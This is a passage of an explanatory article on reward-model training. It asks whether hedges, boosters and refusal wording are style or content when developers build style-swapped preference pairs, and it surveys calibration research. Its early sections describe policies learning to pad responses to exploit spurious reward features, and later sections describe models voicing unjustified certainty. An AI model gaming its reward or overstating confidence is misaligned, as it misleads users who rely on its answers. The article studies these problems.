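# Hedging, expressed confidence and refusal wording in reward model training: style or content?

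## What are style-swapped preference pairs, and what do they assume?

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses, and its scores are meant to predict how much people would like them. Asking people about every response would be slow and expensive, so developers ask about a limited number, train the reward model on their choices, and let it score the rest. They then use the scores to train the policy, the language model that writes responses for users. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

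People's choices between responses correlate with features such as length, bullet points or a cheerful opening phrase, so a reward model can end up rewarding the feature instead of the quality it happens to accompany. One remedy is to add style-swapped pairs, which are artificial pairs of responses that differ only in such a feature, and train the reward model to ignore the difference. This looks sensible for length or emoji, but less obviously so for words like "probably" and "certainly" or for the wording of a refusal, because those words may be part of what the response tells the reader.

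### From preference pairs to a policy

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the better one. The usual way to turn such labels into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

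P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people would choose A about 82 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). In the example, the loss is 0.20 if people chose A. If they chose B, it is 1.70, and training raises B's score relative to A's.

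This loss does not depend on why people chose as they did. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the longer response wins in 80% of the pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process, without using the prompt. They also show that when length always rises and falls with quality, ordinary training cannot distinguish labels driven by length from labels driven by quality.

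The policy then inherits the mistake. In the standard set-up, developers train it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, KL measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. A point of reward earned by padding counts for exactly as much as a point earned by a correct answer. If every extra paragraph brings half a point and β is small, the policy will learn to write extra paragraphs.

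*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why more data of the same kind would not help. It analyzes a simplified policy trained directly on preference pairs, whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of features. Some of these are "core" features, which preferences depend on, and the rest are spurious. A spurious feature can gain weight because it predicts the winner directly, as length does when longer responses win more often. It can also gain weight through what the paper calls leakage, when it correlates with a core feature. For example, longer responses tend to be more complete, so length gets some of the weight that should go to completeness. Both patterns are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, so a larger sample from it would have them too. To get a different result, developers have to change the training objective or the kind of pairs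 they use.

### Length, the easy case

Changing the pairs makes the most intuitive sense for length. "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" and "At sea level, the temperature at which water comes to the boil is 100 °C" state the same fact. If a reward model scores the second sentence higher, the extra words are the likely reason.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, built pairs on this principle. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer response won, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the responses in two ways. The first kept the meaning and changed the length, by adding or cutting material such as filler and repetition. The second kept the length roughly constant and changed the content, for instance by removing details or substituting wrong ones. A separate classifier then checked whether the first kind of rewrite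 had preserved the meaning.

Kim and colleagues first used the rewrites to diagnose length bias. If a reward model scores A above B, but the order reverses when either response is rewritten at a different length with the same content, then the original ranking depended on length. The researchers counted a pair as biased when more than half of its rewrites reversed the order, which happened for 47% of the pairs. They then retrained reward models on the reversed pairs, together with pairs of equal length in which one response had worse content.

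Correcting the reward model had a large effect on the policy. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of a rival, the policy trained with the uncorrected reward model won 19% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. The policy trained with the corrected one won 37%, with responses a little over half as long. On real pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, the reward model's accuracy rose from 25% to only 49%, so it had stopped favouring length but was still no better than chance on those pairs.

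Kim and colleagues state three assumptions: that a response splits, at least approximately, into content and length; that a rewriter can change one and preserve the other; and that when two responses have about the same length, any difference in preference reflects the quality of the content. The third is the weakest, since two responses of equal length can also differ in formatting, warmth or expressed confidence. Their working definition of "fixed content" covers responses that convey the same meaning despite variations in tone, redundancy or structure, so it excludes tone from content. This does little harm in a study of length, but anyone who applied the definition to hedging would have decided whether hedging is style or content before examining any pairs.

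### What a tie label does

Kim and colleagues gave each of their pairs a winner. A more common choice for style-swapped pairs is a tie label, which marks neither response as better. Write d for the difference between the two scores. The loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

which is the average of the losses for the two possible winners. It is smallest, at 0.69, when d is zero, and grows as the scores move apart in either direction; at d = 2 it is 1.13. Its slope is ½ tanh(d/2). A tie therefore has no effect on a model that already scores the two responses equally, and a stronger effect the more the scores differ.

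What the model learns from the correction depends on how the two responses differ. Moya and colleagues define a tie as two responses with identical core features and different spurious ones, so the gradient changes only the weights on spurious features, as a developer would want. In practice, they build the pairs by applying a known transformation to the preferred response, which keeps the core features only approximately the same. If the edit also alters a core feature, part of the correction goes to the weight on that feature.

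### The causal assumption

A method called CROME, from Google DeepMind and university partners, rests on an explicit version of the split between core and spurious. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, write Q for the query and A for the answer. The answer has causal attributes C(A), such as factuality and relevance, and spurious attributes SP(A), such as length and formatting. The true reward R* depends only on the query and the causal attributes:

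R*(Q, A) = f*(Q, C(A)), and so R* ⊥ SP(A) | Q, C(A)

The symbol ⊥ stands for independence. Once the query and an answer's causal attributes are known, the answer's length adds no information about the reward it deserves, even though length may well correlate with quality across a whole dataset. Two answers with the same causal attributes therefore deserve the same score, however different they look. The assumption also implies that the link between causal attributes and reward would hold with new annotators or a new source of answers, while the correlations with spurious attributes might change.

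CROME turns this into two kinds of training pair. In a causal pair, a language model rewrites an answer to make one causal attribute better or worse, and the label favours the better version. In one published example, the request was for a table of two causes of global warming, and the model made the answer less accurate by replacing the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with one that they "make the sky brighter". The other kind pairs two answers with an irrelevant question and labels them a tie. For example, CROME takes two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, and attaches them to a question about two standards for serial cables. Neither answer helps with that question, so neither deserves a higher score, and any remaining differences between them should not affect the score.

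This teaches indifference to style indirectly. Srivastava and colleagues object to editing an answer's style directly and labelling the result a tie, because it is hard to ensure that such an edit leaves the meaning alone. It is also hard to list every spurious attribute in advance. Their irrelevant-query ties gave better average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than ties made from paraphrases. *RRM*, by Liu and colleagues, had already labelled pairs of off-topic answers as ties. With these ties and its causal pairs combined, CROME did well on length without any edits aimed at length. On 1,105 test pairs in which the correct response was at least 20 tokens shorter than the incorrect one, an ordinary reward model chose correctly 65% of the time and CROME's model 83%.

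The formula doesn't specify which attributes are causal, and in CROME a language model decides this rather than a person. For each query, the model is prompted to list five important and mutually exclusive attributes, with weights that add up to 1. For the global-warming table it named accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). Elsewhere in the same paper, formatting and length are the standard examples of spurious attributes. The two treatments of format are consistent because the user had asked for a table, but they show that the same attribute can be causal for one query and spurious for another.

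Different models also draw this line differently. Srivastava and colleagues compared the lists that two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, produced for 50 queries. On average, about three and a half of the five attributes matched. One query asks what follows from a description of a baby dressed in pink, and the right answer is that it is not possible to tell. Both models listed "confidence" for that query.

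So by CROME's own procedure, expressed confidence can be a causal attribute. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead treat the related features of tone and "template-like expressions" as surface properties to neutralise, along with formatting and verbosity. Their method rewrites the preferred response by rule and gives less weight to training pairs whose scores shift a lot as a result. They concede that the rewrites may occasionally alter useful information. If a rewrite removed a justified "probably", a large shift in score could be the right reaction, but the method would still give the pair less weight.

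### Imperfect rewrites, and rewriting twice

Even when the attribute is well chosen, the rewriter must change it and nothing else, and language models are not that precise. In one rewrite from CROME's published example, a model had to make an answer about global warming less concise while strictly preserving everything else. The original answer included the claim that cleared land reflects less sunlight. The rewrite kept that claim but added that, once the trees are gone, the sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming", which contradicts it. A model given a second prompt, to check that only conciseness had changed, approved the rewrite.

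*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies such side effects and presents a way to estimate how much an attribute changes a reward model's score despite them. The natural method is to rewrite a response so that the attribute flips, then compare the two scores. But the rewriter, OpenAI's GPT-4o, nearly always corrects typos too, whatever the instruction, so the difference in scores includes the effect of those corrections.

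To show how much a rewriter's unintended changes can distort a comparison, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not affect the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, beginning "It", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with "It" again. The spelling stayed correct and the score was still −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites and finds no effect, because unintended changes that GPT-4o makes to both texts, such as fixing the spelling, cancel out.

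The correction depends on two conditions. The rewriter's stray changes must be equally likely in both directions, so that it fixes as many errors when adding the attribute as when removing it. The effects of those changes and of the attribute on the reward model's score must also add together without interacting. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is an unbiased estimate of the attribute's effect when both conditions hold.

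RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of how people have measured it. This is in tension with the 47% that Kim and colleagues reported, though the two groups tested different reward models and both may be right about their own. But Kim and colleagues compared rewritten responses with originals, and their classifier checked only for changes of meaning, so some of their reversals probably came from the general polish that a rewriter adds.

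RATE measures an attribute's effect on reward by comparing two rewrites, so that unintended changes from rewriting cancel out, but those changes can remain in a training pair made from an original and its rewrite. In a sample that Reber and colleagues print, the original response apologises for not understanding the question and asks what the user means by "task rabbit". GPT-4o was told to make the sentiment positive and change nothing else, but it returned "Certainly!" and an explanation of the service of that name, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite, back to negative sentiment, still explained the service and scored 0.094. The difference between the two rewrites attributes less than half of the original increase to sentiment, which seems a fair correction. But a developer who labelled the original and the first rewrite as a tie would teach the reward model that admitting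 confusion and giving an answer deserve the same score.

Double rewriting cannot correct for some changes because they come with the attribute itself. When told to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, GPT-4o produced "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues consider the attribute ill-defined in such cases, and leave out datasets where they are common. They add that rewrites have no ground truth, so whether a rewrite is good enough remains a matter of judgment. If replacing "perhaps" with "certainly" changes the claim, it does so in every rewrite, and the measured effect of "style" includes that change.

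### Hedges, boosters and refusals

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests reward models by attaching the same sycophantic prefix to 80% of the preferred responses in a dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. Style and content are perfectly separable in this case because the prefix can be removed without changing another word of the response.

Expressions of confidence are not attached in this way. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim or the speaker's commitment to it, such as "probably", "I think" or "as far as I know". A booster, such as "certainly" or "there is no doubt that", strengthens the claim or commitment. Readers get much of their information about how far to trust a response from its hedges and boosters. Calibration is how well the expressed confidence matches the facts. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the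 claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. Adding or removing a hedge can therefore make a response better or worse calibrated even when every other word stays the same.

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked, in whole or in part. Its wording can include an apology, a reason, a warning, or a referral to other help. Some of these may be as easy to separate from the content as a prefix is, but a referral to a doctor or lawyer seems different because the user can act on it.

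Hedging, expressed confidence and refusal wording are tempting targets for style-swapped pairs because they are short, easy to edit, and look more like style than content. Labeling such a pair a tie removes a bias if a rewriter can change the attribute while keeping the content fixed. Otherwise, the label teaches the reward model an error. A prefix added to the response meets this condition completely, and length meets it fairly well.

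## When does a hedge change what a response says?

A hedge weakens a claim or the speaker's commitment to it, two senses that come from different work in linguistics. Deleting a hedge that weakens the claim itself changes the content of a response, while a hedge that only weakens the speaker's commitment can more plausibly be called style.

### Approximators and shields

The linguist George Lakoff made "hedge" a technical term in a 1972 paper on fuzzy concepts. He used it for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and his best-known example is "sort of". Adding "sort of" changes which sentences are true. "A robin is sort of a bird" sounds false, because a robin simply is a bird. "A penguin is sort of a bird" sounds about right, and "a cow is sort of a bird" sounds false again.

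Ellen Prince, Joel Frader and Charles Bosk (1982) studied how doctors talk to one another and found that the term "hedge" covered two kinds of expression. An approximator changes the claim. "She weighs about 40 kilos" is true of a patient who weighs 41, but "she weighs exactly 40 kilos" is not. A shield changes how strongly the speaker commits to the claim. A doctor who says "I think she weighs 40 kilos" gives the same weight as one who says "she weighs 40 kilos", but with less commitment. Naming someone else as the source, as in "according to her mother", is also a shield.

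Approximators such as "about" are content on any view, though deleting one sometimes does little harm. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and language models express uncertainty, that people already treat round numbers as approximate. Deleting "about" from "about 50 patients" therefore changes little, but deleting it from "about 52 patients" makes it sound as if somebody counted.

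Shields look more like style, but linguists disagree about whether "probably" and "might" are shields. Prince, Frader and Bosk count "probably" as one. On that view, a doctor who says "it's probably bacterial" claims that the infection is bacterial and signals some doubt. Many semanticists instead treat the probability as part of the claim. In one family of theories that Ulmer and colleagues mention, the sentence is true whenever the probability exceeds some threshold, so it could be true even if the infection turns out to be viral. Sentences like "if it's probably bacterial, start antibiotics" support the semanticists, because "probably" is part of the condition there, which is hard to explain if the word only signals doubt about an assertion. Replies support the shield view, because someone who answers "no, it isn't" is normally denying that the infection is bacterial rather than disputing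 a probability.

The dispute matters less than it seems for a preference pair. A doctor who drops the "probably" without new evidence has either made a different claim or given a stronger guarantee for the same one, and the patient may be worse off in either case. A more practical test is whether a sensible reader would act differently depending on which version they read.

### One diagnosis in six versions

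Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a rash that appeared while their child was taking amoxicillin, a penicillin antibiotic. Many such rashes come from the infection rather than the drug. An allergic child should avoid penicillins, but a mistaken allergy label can mean years of second-choice antibiotics. A test can usually show whether the child is allergic.

| Version | Wording | Should the parent act differently? |
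|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The rash is an allergic reaction to amoxicillin." | This is the baseline: ask for another antibiotic and tell future doctors about the allergy. |
| Booster | "The rash is certainly an allergic reaction to amoxicillin." | Yes, if the parent was still considering a test, which now seems pointless. |
| "Probably" | "The rash is probably an allergic reaction to amoxicillin." | Yes: ask for another antibiotic now, but have the child tested before accepting the label. |
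| "I think" | "I think the rash is an allergic reaction to amoxicillin." | Yes, in much the same way, if the phrase reflects real doubt. |
| Polite softener | "I'm sorry to say that the rash is an allergic reaction to amoxicillin." | No. |
| Stock disclaimer | The plain sentence, followed by "AI can make mistakes." | No, if every response ends like this. |

"I think" is grammatically a statement about the speaker, but readers apparently take it as an estimate of probability, much like "likely". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined several psychology studies into a table of the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. "Likely" was rated at 65.5% and "I think" at 63%. A rewriting rule that kept "likely" as content but deleted "I think" as style would therefore be hard to defend.

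Deleting a booster such as "I'm sure" may also make a response sound more certain, which is the opposite of what a developer who removes boosters would want. In the same table, "sure" stands for 83%, slightly less than "very likely" at 85%. The table has no entry for plain statements, but most people would presumably take "the rash is an allergic reaction" as firmer than 83%.

A disclaimer attached to every answer is the clearest case of wording that can be removed without changing what a response says. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested how risk warnings affect people's attitudes to language models as a source of health information. The warnings lowered trust on every scale, including willingness to follow the advice, but had no significant effect on how able people felt to decide when to rely on a model. This is what one would expect, since a sentence that accompanies good and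 bad answers alike can make readers warier of all of them but can't help them tell which are good. The disclaimer would be an informative hedge if a model added it only to its less reliable answers.

### Doubt, politeness and self-protection

People also use the same hedging word for different purposes. "It might be an allergy" normally expresses doubt. But a tactful teacher can say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", an example from Ulmer and colleagues, to a student who has plainly misunderstood it. A manufacturer who writes that a tablet "may cause drowsiness" could be guarding against complaints about a side effect that nobody doubts.

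One way to tell these uses apart is to ask what would make the speaker drop the hedge. Speakers drop an epistemic hedge when they get better evidence, a polite hedge when they are talking to an old friend rather than the boss, and a self-protective hedge when nobody could blame them for a mistake. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people hedge more with listeners of higher status and when the consequences are serious. Listeners take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if both conditions are equally common, perhaps because they expect speakers to soften bad news.

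Language models have picked up some of these habits. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and told them to play various roles, such as an employee who wants to impress the boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both forms. The questions were the same throughout, so their difficulty can't explain the additional hedging. Calibration also varied widely by model and role, with boosters and hedges ranging from matching right and wrong answers perfectly to being attached to the wrong ones. Some of a model's hedges are therefore social in origin. A developer has good reason to want a reward model to ignore those, but the word "might" alone doesn't show whether a hedge is social or reflects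 uncertainty about the answer.

Vagueness differs from hedging, though rewriters can easily confuse the two. A claim is vague when its boundaries are unclear, however sure the speaker is. "The side effects are certainly mild" is vague and unhedged, while "the dose is probably 400 milligrams" is precise and hedged. A model told to remove the uncertainty from the second sentence might return "the usual dose is moderate", which has no hedge and is hard to get wrong but no longer tells the patient how much to take. Hedges can also be vague. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere between 17% and 89%, with an average of 42%.

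Even the averages depend on the study. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses human values from an earlier experiment, where "likely" means 80% and "possible" means 60%. That puts "likely" about 15 points above its value in Duan and colleagues' table. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) responds to this by treating the meaning of a hedge as a distribution over readers instead of a single number. The mean is the confidence a typical reader perceives, and a narrower distribution means readers agree more. Two hedges can have the same mean even though readers disagree much more about one of them, so swapping them would change what some readers learn.

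### What if a model's hedges mean nothing?

So far the speaker has had a reason to hedge, but a language model might write "probably" only because the word is common in the kind of text it imitates. If so, its hedged answers would be right as often as its unhedged ones, and readers would be wrong to take the hedges seriously. Deleting them would lose no information and might even help readers. Regardless of how linguists analyse the word, a tie label would then be correct for two responses that differ only in "probably".

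This is the best argument for treating hedges as style, and it depends on a fact about models that researchers can check. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (which anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one missing essential information. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions, and answered the rest. No one had asked them to express confidence, so any hedges were unprompted.

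The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one (counting ties as half), was 0.56. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, where they had to guess what the question was about, and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

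These numbers can also be read as evidence that hedges are content, although the argument for style looks strong. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a reader could use the hedge to judge whether a single answer was probably wrong or probably right. Without the hedges, the reader could only assume the overall error rate, about 44%, for every answer. The models' main failing was that three quarters of their wrong answers had no hedge, and removing the existing hedges would not help with that.

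Sadi and colleagues may also have understated the signal. Their raters grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, and their instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging.

### Hedges and internal confidence

A model can hedge faithfully and still be wrong, if its own confidence is misplaced. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore compared epistemic markers with internal confidence instead of accuracy. They estimated it by having the model answer the same question several more times and asking another model which of the new answers contradicted each sentence of the original. If two out of ten did, the model's confidence in that sentence was 0.8. Averaging over all the sentences in which a model used "I think" on one task gives the internal confidence of that marker:

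MIC(marker, model, task) = average of [1 − share of new answers that contradict the sentence]

A model could use hedges with meanings that readers don't share. If it always wrote "perhaps" when its confidence was 0.9, the word would still carry information, although readers would misunderstand it.

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets and told them to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain. Within a task, each marker expressed a fairly stable level of confidence. Its average on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with that marker to within 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When they applied averages from one task to another, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. The same model's "I think" may therefore express different levels of confidence in different subjects.

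The markers were also hard to tell apart. On a typical dataset, the spread of their averages was only 8% to 29% of the mean. In Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, most of the consistency in the markers' order across tasks came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, rather than from differences between hedges such as "perhaps" and "probably". Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, and with it included, the rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.86 for Gemini and 0.88 for Qwen. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27, though one small model's stayed at 0.78.

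This suggests that replacing one hedge with another in a training pair loses little information about the model's confidence, while deleting the hedge may lose more. But the replacement can matter a great deal to readers, because they attach different probabilities to the two words.

Using a larger model does not seem to solve this problem. The larger models in the study used markers more stably, but their markers were, if anything, less distinct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most capable, had one of the two narrowest spreads, at 8%. Liu and Cohan also gave four of the models a prompt saying they had good access to their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this prompt brings hedging closer to human usage, but here it made the markers even less distinct.

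Duan and colleagues approached the private vocabulary from the other end, by working out from a model's record what each of its words ought to mean. They prompted models to express uncertainty in words, noted which answers were right, and fitted a value to every marker so that the values predicted correctness as well as possible. For GPT-4o, on a set of science questions, some of the results were far from human usage:

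| Marker | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Value for people |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 100% | 92% |
| "I think" | 71% | 63% |
| "almost certain" | 68% | 92% |
| "very likely" | 36% | 85% |
| "likely" | 0% | 66% |

These values measure how well the markers predicted right answers on one dataset, not what the markers mean in GPT-4o's answers. The zero for "likely" probably reflects a few cases that all happened to be wrong, rather than a word that always signals error. Still, the pattern bears on the argument that hedges are style, because the markers held information that an ordinary reader would have misread. A reader who took "very likely" at face value would have trusted those answers far too much, but someone who knew how often such answers were wrong could have treated the phrase as a warning. The fitted values also carried over fairly well between models on the same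 dataset, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.72.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) gives more direct evidence that hedges can come from something other than imitating a register. It tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on short puzzles. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it is known not to be in the white one. Asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it might be. If the puzzle also rules out the red box, the model should say that the pencil is in the blue one.

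The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the uncertain puzzles when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5. The researchers then looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that they could strengthen or suppress. In puzzles where the model had hedged correctly, suppressing 20 features associated with uncertainty reduced its correct hedging from 99% to 0%. Strengthening the same features corrected 32 of the 34 cases where it had been wrongly certain. In a version of the task that allowed abstention, strengthening them also replaced 30 of 82 mistaken answers with "I don't know", so the features were not tied to the words "might" and "could".

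This result comes from one small model, and the uncertainty in the puzzles comes from the prompt rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. But it counts against the idea that a model's hedges are always just stylistic.

### What training does to a model's hedges

Whether a hedge carries information also depends on how developers trained the model. Much ordinary training data does little to teach models to hedge well. Ulmer and colleagues counted epistemic markers in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction-tuning datasets. In three of the four, boosters outnumbered hedges, although many of the markers were neutral or ambiguous. Markers that were common in the texts they examined also tended to be common in the responses of commercial models, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53, but Ulmer and colleagues could not tell whether those models had trained on the texts. Preference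 training can then push models further towards confident wording, since reward models tend to score hedged statements lower.

Training can also make hedges a sign of lower accuracy. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained on artificial data in which the reasoning marks individual claims as confident or uncertain. In three of the four models, responses were less accurate when uncertain markers dominated the reasoning. In the most accurate model, the share of correct claims fell from 50% to 41%. The difference is modest, but the models learned to use the markers as a signal of accuracy without separate calibration training.

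Rewarding models directly for expressing uncertainty when they are wrong has larger effects. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in two ways in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. In the first, they trained a model to state a numerical confidence after its answer, rewarding confidence in right answers and penalizing it in wrong ones. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 38 percentage points to 5, while accuracy hardly changed.

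In the second approach, the model could write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned nothing with it. A second component read the model's internal state around the marker and decided whether to look up more information. This system sent 15% of the wrong answers for a second look before training and 88% afterwards.

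The marker's wording was the same before and after, and only its relation to the model's errors had changed. A tie label that did little harm to the first model would have been a serious mistake for the second. Whether hedges are style therefore depends on the policy and its stage of training, and a developer who settles the question for one model can't assume the answer holds for the next.

Such training has limits. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but the researchers measured it differently each time, using the models' words before training and their internal activity afterwards.

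The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on questions further from it they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others, right or wrong. A model that reliably picks the same wrong answer would count as confident by this measure. If developers turned the predictions into hedges, the errors that look most convincing would have no hedge, at least on unfamiliar topics.

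A developer can also leave the model unchanged and correct the wording afterwards. Yeh and colleagues estimated how confident a response would sound to readers, adjusted that estimate to match how often such responses were right, and had a language model rewrite the response with hedges that fit the adjusted figure. This improved calibration by up to 58% across three question-answering benchmarks and five models. AI raters rather than people judged how confident the responses sounded, so the figure may differ for human readers. The rewriting targeted the expression of confidence rather than the answers, and it could not have improved calibration if that wording were only style.

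### What readers do with confidence wording

Readers react to hedges whether or not the hedges are warranted. UC Irvine (2025) reported an experiment in which a model's explanations began with "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence in the answer rose with each increase in stated certainty. It also rose with the length of the explanation, even when longer explanations did not make the answers more accurate. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people, some of them helped by a fictional AI search engine, answered medical questions. When its responses expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants had less confidence in the system and their own answers agreed with it less often.

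These effects can be small. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their own decisions when an AI adviser's certainty was high. But among people who saw no explanation, confidence was only 0.2 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 (5.88 versus 5.68).

Whether this reaction helps readers depends on which messages are hedged. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared two ways of adding hedges to an AI partner's messages. In one condition, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge only the wrong messages. Acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones fell from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant change. In the other condition, the AI system hedged according to its own estimate of uncertainty and missed some of its errors.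 Acceptance of these missed errors rose from 56% to 62%. That rise may be noise, but it would make sense for readers to trust unhedged messages more once they have seen hedges on others.

The largest of these studies, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026), surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. Yet one of the least common ways of checking a response was to ask the chatbot how confident it was. Most people looked things up elsewhere or read the sources.

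Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right in some screenshots and wrong in others. Some participants saw no indicator of reliability. Others saw source icons, a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with confidence wording such as "Plant experts agree on this approach".

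Among people who saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made the same small difference, as the same people rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. High confidence also raised the ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones.

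Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust in the chatbot again. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Correctness had a large effect, with average trust rising by about half a point after a right answer and falling by 1.4 points after a wrong one.

Confidence wording helps a reader who doesn't yet know whether an answer is right, which is the normal situation for someone asking a chatbot about a drug. It is therefore not superficial, even if it stops mattering once the reader knows. The more serious limitation is that only one of the five indicators used wording, and its low-confidence version about snake plants included the claim that few sources gave the same instructions, which is information about the evidence as well as a hedge. The participants also rated their trust and did not have to act on the answer.

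Users can misunderstand even explicit confidence indicators. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". An unjustified "certainly" would overstate the probability that the answer was right and also lead that participant to skip a check that might have caught the error.

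## Why can no fixed preference for or against hedging be right?

An unjustified "probably" can mislead readers too, by making them check something that was never in doubt. Whether a hedge helps or harms depends on how likely the claim is to be true. A reward model that always rewards or always penalises hedges doesn't account for that probability, so it will score some responses wrongly.

### Scoring a single claim

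In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If a response expresses confidence c in a claim, its loss is (1 − c)² when the claim is true and c² when it is false. If the claim has a chance p of being true, the expected loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

Multiplying this out and regrouping gives

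(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't contain c, so wording can't reduce it. The first term is zero when c equals p and grows as c moves away in either direction. The expected loss is therefore smallest when the response expresses the real probability that the claim is true, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

Suppose readers treat the plain version of an answer as certain (c = 1) and the hedged version as 60% certain (c = 0.6), close to the 63% that people gave "I think" in the table by Duan and colleagues.

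| Chance that the claim is true | Expected loss, plain | Expected loss, hedged | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | Plain |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 | Hedged |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.28 | Hedged |

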